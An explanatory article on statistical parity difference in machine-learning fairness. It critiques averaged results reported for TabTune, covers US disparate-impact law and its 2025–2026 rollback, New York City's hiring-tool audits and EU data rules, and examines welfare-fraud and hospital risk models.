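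When base rates differ between groups, parity rules out perfect accuracy, and an accuracy-parity curve shows how much accuracy a given method loses as it approaches parity. The TabTune rows don't form such a curve, because they come from different models and training methods, and nobody adjusted any of them to reach a chosen SPD. Several are bad classifiers. Their low accuracy shows that training went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a working model would have to give up.

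### Which datasets and attributes are in the averages?

In the main text, Tanna and colleagues name three fairness datasets: Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. The accuracy figures they report are too high to come from these three alone. TabPFN's accuracy on Adult was 85.7% in the experiments described earlier. If TabICL did equally well there, it would need to average about 88% on German Credit and COMPAS to reach its overall 87.4%. In the survey by Le Quy and colleagues, logistic regression achieved 69.7% on German Credit and 64.1% on COMPAS.

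The TabTune appendix lists nine datasets, adding credit card clients, student performance, law school admissions, employee attrition, mortgage applications and a health survey. Six of the nine also appear in the survey by Le Quy and colleagues, where logistic regression had an average accuracy of 79.0% on those six. Even with perfect predictions on the other three, the average across all nine would be only 86.0%.

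That logistic regression was weak, scoring 78.6% on Adult, where other researchers have reached about 85%. If a better model gained six percentage points on each of the six datasets, it would still need an average of 92% on the other three to match TabICL. That is possible but seems high. One possible explanation is that the COMPAS features may reveal the outcome. The appendix lists 53 features for COMPAS, and the public file with 53 columns includes the date and charge of any new offence, so a model trained on all of them could use these to tell whether the defendant had reoffended.

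Always predicting the more common label gives a rough baseline for the six shared datasets. It would be correct for 75% of people on average, assuming the labels are the usual ones. Untuned Mitra and fully fine-tuned TabICL are both less accurate than that.

The choice of attributes is even less clear. The appendix lists between two and four sensitive attributes for each of the nine datasets, which gives 13,824 ways to pick one attribute per dataset. The candidates include the column in German Credit that doesn't reveal sex, and employees' satisfaction with their relationships at work. For the Portuguese student data, the appendix lists race or ethnicity, which those data don't contain. They seem to have been confused with a different dataset of exam scores. The mortgage and health datasets have more than two classes, so someone also had to decide which class was favourable.

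Tanna and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem by listing the manual choice of attributes as a limitation that could bias the fairness evaluation. Naming the attributes they used would help more than this warning, because readers could then judge the bias for themselves.

In 28 of the 30 rows, the equalised odds difference is smaller than the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap in true positive rate. That can't happen if the equalised odds difference is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rate, or their sum, because both are at least as large as the true positive gap. An average of the two gaps could be smaller than the true positive gap, but not less than half of it. Fully fine-tuned Mitra has an equalised odds difference of 0.017 and an equal opportunity difference of 0.056, so a plain average doesn't fit either.

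AIF360's signed average could explain Mitra's row, since gaps in opposite directions would cancel, but it is harder to reconcile with the row for fully fine-tuned TabICL. If 0.323 is a signed average, both gaps probably had the same direction in most cases, and the SPD would normally be much larger than 0.055. Perhaps the columns average over different datasets, because the true positive rate is undefined for a group with no favourable labels in the test set. Whatever the reason, readers shouldn't compare these equalised odds figures with those in other papers.

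Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2026) clarify in *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* that they used nine fairness datasets. They repeat the earlier averages for six of the models and again see a clear trade-off. They warn that the hand-picked attributes vary across datasets, but don't name them, break the results down by dataset or give a formula for equalised odds.

The *TabTune* page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists accuracy, weighted F1 and other performance measures but doesn't explain the fairness formulas. Readers can find the formula in the library's open-source code. The code alone doesn't show which sensitive attributes were used, because the user supplies the sensitive column each time the fairness function runs.

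### Why an average SPD has no clear meaning

Even with full documentation, an average SPD over these datasets would be hard to interpret. It might combine a gap between women and men in predicted income with a gap between racial groups in predicted reoffending, and the result would not measure a disparity that anyone experiences.

The datasets also differ in their base-rate gaps, so the same SPD can mean different things. For example, the share of positive labels might differ by 0.30 between groups in one dataset and not at all in another.

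| Classifier | SPD on the first dataset | SPD on the second dataset | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect on both | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Imperfect | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Constant on both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two classifiers have the same average SPD, but the imperfect one halves the gap in the first dataset and creates a gap in the second, where the groups had equal base rates. A ranking by average SPD would put the constant classifier first.

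In the six datasets that appear in both lists, the base-rate gaps average about 0.12 for the attributes that Le Quy and colleagues tested, so a perfect classifier would have an average SPD of about 0.12. The accurate models in the TabTune table have average SPDs between 0.20 and 0.34. The models may widen the gaps in the labels, or the higher values may come from other attributes, finer groups or the three remaining datasets. Tanna and colleagues interpret average SPDs of 0.28 to 0.30 as a sign of balanced performance across groups. By any usual standard, a difference of nearly 30 percentage points is not balanced, and readers can't tell how much of it the models added without knowing the base-rate gaps.

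Another problem with averaging SPD across datasets is that positive and negative values cancel. Across the 15 datasets in the survey by Le Quy and colleagues, logistic regression has a mean SPD of 0.034 but a mean absolute SPD of 0.107. The signed mean also depends on which outcome is coded as positive. In the survey's COMPAS data, reoffending is the positive class, so the SPD of −0.340 means that the classifier predicts reoffending more often for African-American defendants. But under the survey's rule, a negative value indicates discrimination against the other group. Reversing the signs of the two COMPAS datasets alone would raise the signed mean to 0.088.

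An equal-weighted average also gives the 1,000 people in German Credit as much influence as the 48,842 in Adult, although estimates from the smaller dataset have far more random error. The mean difference between two models on the same tasks is somewhat easier to interpret, because the groups and base rates are the same for both. It can still hide that a model improves parity for one attribute and worsens it for another, so the table still needs a row for each dataset.

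### What separate rows reveal

Le Quy and colleagues trained one logistic regression per dataset and tested it on 30% of the data. For each dataset, they report the statistical parity difference (SPD), balanced accuracy and the error rates of both groups. The SPD was exactly zero on three datasets, and the same three had the worst balanced accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | SPD | Prediction |
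| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit card clients | 78.2% | 0.5 | 0 | Nobody defaults |
| Diabetes | 75.8% | 0.5 | 0 | No patient returns to hospital within 30 days |
| OULAD, an online university | 67.5% | 0.5 | 0 | Every student passes |

The survey describes zero as the best value of statistical parity but doesn't connect it with the poor balanced accuracy. The error rates in the same table show that the classifier never predicted the positive class on the first two datasets and always predicted it on the third. Giving everyone the same prediction makes the statistical parity difference zero and also results in poor balanced accuracy.

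The models may still have learned something. Le Quy and colleagues also report ABROCA, which compares between groups how well a model's scores separate the two labels across all possible cut-offs. ABROCA would be zero if everyone had the same score, but it was between 0.009 and 0.022 on these three datasets, so the scores varied. A different cut-off would therefore have produced a mix of predictions, possibly with a large SPD.

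Ricci, a dataset of 118 firefighters who applied for promotion, is the opposite case. The classifier was correct about everyone in the test set, so its equalised odds difference was zero, but its SPD was 0.171. Because the predictions were perfect, this SPD equals the gap between groups in the test labels. In the full dataset, that gap is 0.30. The two gaps differ because of which 35 or so people were chosen for the test set, so a single SPD from such a small group can establish little.

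Separate rows also let readers correct mistakes in the text. Le Quy and colleagues name Bank Marketing as the dataset with the worst statistical parity, but its SPD in the table is only 0.015, while the largest is 0.357, for a Dutch census. The small value for Bank Marketing is weak evidence of fairness, since the classifier found only 15% to 17% of the people who subscribed, and its accuracy of 88.6% was barely above the 88.3% achieved by always predicting the same outcome.

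### A reading order

A reader who checks SPD first may accept a low value before finding out whether the classifier works. The survey's row for law students is an example. The task is to predict who will pass the bar exam, the qualifying exam for US lawyers, at the first attempt, and the groups are white and non-white students. Some figures below are approximate because they combine error rates on the test set with base rates from the full dataset.

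1. Start with the constant baseline. Predicting that everyone passes would be correct for 89.0% of students, and logistic regression is correct for 90.7%. The model is slightly useful. If it had done no better than the baseline, its SPD would not be worth comparing with anyone else's.

2. Find the base-rate gap. In the full dataset, 92.1% of white students passed and 72.3% of non-white students did, a gap of 0.198. The SPD is 0.194, so the predictions reproduce the existing gap almost exactly. That alone doesn't show whether the model treats the groups alike.

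3. Compare accuracy overall and within each group. It is about 93% for white students and 80% for non-white students, while the constant baselines are 92% and 72%. Most of the model's improvement over the baseline therefore comes from non-white students, even though they are the smaller group and its accuracy for them is lower.

4. Look at the error-rate gaps. The model predicts a pass for 99.6% of the white students who passed and 91.0% of the non-white students who did. Among students who failed, it wrongly predicts a pass for 89% of the white students but only 47% of the non-white students. This is a gap of 0.42, which neither the accuracy nor the SPD would lead a reader to expect.

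5. Check the interval. The test set has about 6,200 students, which gives 95% intervals of roughly ±0.03 for the SPD and ±0.07 for the gap in false positive rate. Chance in the choice of test students can't account for either gap. It could easily do so in a dataset the size of Ricci.

6. Only then compare models, using the same people, the same groups and a similar overall selection rate. A rival might have a smaller SPD because it recognised more of the white students who would fail, which would also make it more accurate. Another might get the same SPD by wrongly predicting a pass for more of the non-white students who would fail. The SPD can't distinguish between them, but accuracy and the error rates can.

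## What happens when parity is measured on real decisions about people?

In US law, a gap in selection rates can start a discrimination case even if nobody intended to discriminate. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a neutral-looking rule, such as a test or a credit score, disproportionately excludes a protected group and the decision-maker can't justify the rule. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of their group.

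The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company, in North Carolina, required a high school diploma for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company also required aptitude tests, and it could not show that either requirement was related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to exclude Black workers.

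### The four-fifths rule

Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb for spotting such cases. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, regulators generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The permitted gap therefore shrinks with the highest rate, from 12 percentage points when that rate is 60% to one point when it is 5%.

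The Ricci dataset, in which the pass rates of white and non-white firefighters differ by 0.30, comes from a real case. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held written and oral exams for promotion:

| Exam and group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1 |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
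| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | 1 |
| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

Every ratio for a minority group is far below 0.8. The gap in pass rates between white and Black candidates was about 27 percentage points on both exams, but the 95% interval runs from 1 to 52 points for lieutenants and from −12 to 65 for captains. Under the guidelines, a low ratio based on small numbers may not show adverse impact.

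Large samples cause the opposite problem. If an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.96, well above the 80% threshold, yet the gap is too large to put down to chance. Courts therefore look at significance tests as well as the ratio, and many have questioned why the threshold should be 80%.

The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that a plaintiff who establishes the gap must also show that a particular selection procedure causes it. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good alternative with less effect on the group.

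New Haven threw out the results before going through that process because it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters who had passed then sued for disparate treatment. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four, finding that the city had acted illegally in discarding the results. The majority agreed that the pass rates, with an SPD of 0.30, were unequal enough to open a disparate-impact case. But it found the exams job-related, and saw no strong evidence that the city had turned down an equally valid alternative.

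### The position in the United States in late 2026

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate impact as far as possible. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can change what federal agencies enforce. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and settlements that rely on the theory.

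The agencies then began to change their own rules. In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The regulation had endorsed an "effects test" for lenders since 1977, but the new version, in force since July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. SPD is poor evidence that a lender did this, because profiling and reliance on wealth gave exactly the same SPD in the two scenarios that Hardt and colleagues constructed.

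In hiring, the main agency is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the EEOC had sent the White House, for review, its plan to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Later that month the EEOC also withdrew its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, a common example of a neutral criterion with unequal effects.

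These changes matter more in some areas than in others, because private individuals can bring some of the cases themselves:

| Area | Federal change | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Guidelines under review for rescission | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, private lawsuits, state law |
| Mortgages | Effects test removed from credit rules; similar housing rules proposed for repeal | Fair Housing Act, private lawsuits, state law |
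| Other credit | Effects test removed from credit rules | State law; federal claims if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Federally funded schools and transport | Disparate-impact rules rescinded | Claims of intentional discrimination |

The housing proposal is from HUD (2026), the federal housing department. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) report the changes in the last row. The retreat has the greatest effect there, because only the government could enforce disparate-impact rules against recipients of federal money. In consumer protection, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate-impact enforcement in August.

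The Justice Department says employers can justify a test by showing that it is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, an easier standard than business necessity. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the department's opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds the courts. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty over whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintended bias. An employer that stops could still face a private lawsuit and would have no analysis of its own to use in its defense.

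Private and state cases continue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to proceed together against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. They allege that its recommendations have a disparate impact on older applicants. Two months later Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement under state law with Earnest, a student lender. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college.

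### The arguments for and against disparate-impact liability

Critics of judging employers and lenders by parity argue that groups can differ in qualifications or credit history for reasons a particular employer or lender didn't cause, so a gap in selection rates may be weak evidence about its conduct. Executive Order 14281 criticises what it calls a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. Critics add that employers who want to avoid lawsuits have an incentive to equalise the rates by considering race, which the law forbids.

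The first complaint is overstated. The law gives employers a defence that some use successfully, and cases can also fail before an employer needs it. In 2013 a federal judge dismissed the EEOC's suit over an employer's criminal and credit checks as "a theory in search of facts to support it". The complaint about incentives is stronger. A defence that takes years of litigation to establish is expensive, and New Haven chose to discard an exam rather than defend it. A clear and affordable way to prove that a test is valid would reduce the pressure to do this. The guidelines that the EEOC plans to withdraw provided one, and the National Law Review calls them a safe harbour for employers.

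Supporters argue that the disparate-impact doctrine removes barriers that serve no purpose, whether or not anyone can prove a motive. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it accepted a related argument that such claims can expose unconscious or disguised prejudice. The argument seems especially strong for classifiers. A model trained on thousands of columns has no intentions, and its developers may not know which columns stand in for race. If only deliberate discrimination counted, a lender could keep using a model with a large and pointless disparity as long as nobody had intended it.

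For credit, the dispute is also about what Congress meant. The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other statutes. The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Act's phrase "on the basis of" and 50 years of consistent interpretation support claims based on effects. The CFPB's own account of the history includes a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and naming *Griggs* as a guide. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and much depends on whether a judge gives more weight to the Act's wording, which favours the CFPB, or to its history, which favours the other side.

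Two lawsuits now put it before the lower courts. Fair housing groups filed the first in Washington in May 2026 (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Rouzer writes for the NCLC, which represents those plaintiffs.

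### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 removes many of the choices researchers make by hand. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor must report an impact ratio, calculated as in the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

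Reporting combinations improves on common practice. In the earlier loan example, where women in one racial group and men in the other did well, the ratio was 1 for sex and 1 for race, but it would be 20% / 80% = 0.25 for the combinations.

Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This comparison can greatly understate the disparity in who gets selected. Suppose two groups are the same size, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, it interviews about 6.3% of the first group and 3.7% of the second, a ratio of 0.59.

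The law covers neither age nor disability, so a fully compliant audit would not address the claims against Workday. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. They may also use data pooled from several employers, which can hide what the tool does at any one of them. The ratios don't show whether the tool picks good workers. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

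A more basic problem is that few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool largely determines the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to conclude that its tool is exempt, so the published ratios are probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

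Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Who is allowed to collect the data?

Even if a regulator fixes the formula and the groups, measuring parity requires knowing who belongs to each group. In the United States, mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, but the law generally forbids lenders to ask for this information for most other consumer loans. A regulator can therefore calculate a racial gap in mortgage approvals directly, but for car loans it has to estimate race from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors. According to NCLC, the 2026 credit rule left these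 provisions on collecting information unchanged.

Employers' records of race, ethnicity and sex may become scarcer. Private employers with at least 100 workers file an annual report, the EEO-1, on the race, ethnicity and sex of their staff in ten job categories. Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that the EEOC has used these reports to identify disparities and guide investigations. In July 2026 the commissioners voted 2–1 for a proposal to abolish them, arguing, according to Employment Law Worldview, that the agency doesn't need the data to enforce the law. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of hiring procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. If an employer kept no such records, neither the employer nor a rejected applicant's lawyer could calculate an SPD.

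New York's audits depend on the same form, because Local Law 144 takes its categories from the EEO-1. Morgan Lewis reports that in 2025 the EEOC removed the option to report non-binary employees. A federal change to the form can therefore affect which disparities a city audit has to report.

In the European Union, the main obstacle to measuring parity is privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European bank can compare women with men far more easily than it can compare ethnic groups, even if the ethnic gap is larger.

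Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act creates an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The use must be strictly necessary, and the exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, document why they were needed and delete them once the bias is corrected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026.

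A company that is allowed to use sensitive data may not have it. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, then surveys the applicants about their ethnicity. Everyone answers except half of the refused applicants in group B. Among those who answered, the approval rate for B is 40 / 70 = 57%, so the 20-point gap appears to be only 3 points. Asking before the decision would avoid this bias, but applicants might reasonably worry about how the lender would use their answers.

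### Three systems in use or on trial

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff then review the flagged requests. The department analysed the model's fairness in February 2024, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for disparities by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

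The department had chosen the attributes itself. It blacked out the details that would have shown which groups the model picked out and by how much, so nobody outside could calculate an SPD or judge whether the disparities were large. The department concluded that using the model remained reasonable and proportionate, mainly because a person makes the final decision. That gives some protection against wrongly losing money, but it does little for an honest claimant who has to wait for an advance during the check.

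It is clearer how often such checks fall on honest people for another of the department's systems, which selected housing benefit claims for review. *The Guardian* found in 2024 that the system had marked about 200,000 people's legitimate claims as high-risk over three years, about two-thirds of all the claims it marked that way.

Amsterdam was much more open about Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025, with access to the city's documents and results. The city trained the model on past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and previous benefits. It excluded sex, age and nationality from the inputs, but used them, along with migration background, to check the results.

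The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training cases, and the disparity shrank. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being better at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

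This was a sensible decision, and the accuracy result alone would have justified it, because the model exposed more people to investigation without finding problems more reliably. The reversal also shows why a fairness test on past cases can't replace a trial. The correction had worked on the people investigated in the past, but new applicants were different from them.

The third system is a commercial risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues examined its effects at one large hospital in a 2019 paper in *Science*. They compared patients who identified as Black with those who identified as white, and left out other groups. The programme automatically considered patients whose scores were in the top 3%. Of these, 17.7% were Black, compared with about 12% of all the patients in the study.

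Those shares imply selection rates of roughly 4.4% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients, so the SPD was about 1.6 points in favour of Black patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The model predicted future medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. If the hospital had selected patients by health, 46.5% of those in the top 3% would have been Black, and the SPD would have been about 10 points. An auditor who knew only the 1.6-point SPD might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

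Reaching parity would therefore have made the problem worse. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias they had measured by 84%. This improvement came from choosing a better label, and no adjustment to the selection rates could have achieved it.

### What the same gap means in different settings

The seriousness of a gap depends on what the favourable outcome is and who pays for mistakes:

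| Setting | Favourable outcome | Cost of wrongly giving it | Cost of wrongly withholding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit | Loan approved | Lender loses money and borrower falls into debt | A reliable borrower goes without |
| Hiring | Interview or job | Employer gets a weaker worker, and a better candidate may lose the place | A good candidate is rejected |
| Fraud investigation | No investigation | Fraud continues | An honest person faces delay and suspicion |
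| Medical triage | Earlier or extra care | A sicker patient may have to wait | A sick patient gets worse |

In fraud investigation, the four-fifths rule can be badly misleading. If an agency investigates 10% of one group and 15% of another, then 90% and 85% get the favourable outcome of not being investigated. The ratio of those rates is 0.94, which easily passes, although members of the second group are 50% more likely to be investigated. Readers should therefore see the ratio of the investigation rates too.

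Credit differs from hiring mainly because a bank can often approve another borrower without refusing anyone, while an employer with one vacancy can't. Comparing applicants with similar finances also answers many complaints about credit. After customers accused the Apple Card of giving women lower limits than men, New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants. It reported in 2021 that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. As with the Berkeley admissions, this finding answers the charge of unequal treatment but doesn't explain why women's and men's circumstances might differ.

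The case for parity is weakest in triage because care should go to the people who need it, as in Hertweck and colleagues' example of a congenital disorder. The useful comparison is between equally ill patients in each group, provided the hospital measures illness directly instead of through past spending.

Such comparisons need reliable labels, and decision-makers often have them only for some people. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, an employer doesn't see how rejected candidates would have worked, and a welfare agency finds fraud only in the claims it investigates. Whether someone was selected is known for everyone, which is a practical reason to begin with SPD. To go beyond SPD, a welfare agency can investigate a small random sample of claims, including ones its model rates as low-risk, to estimate how common fraud is in each group and how often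 the model is wrong. The drawback is that some honest claimants are investigated by chance.
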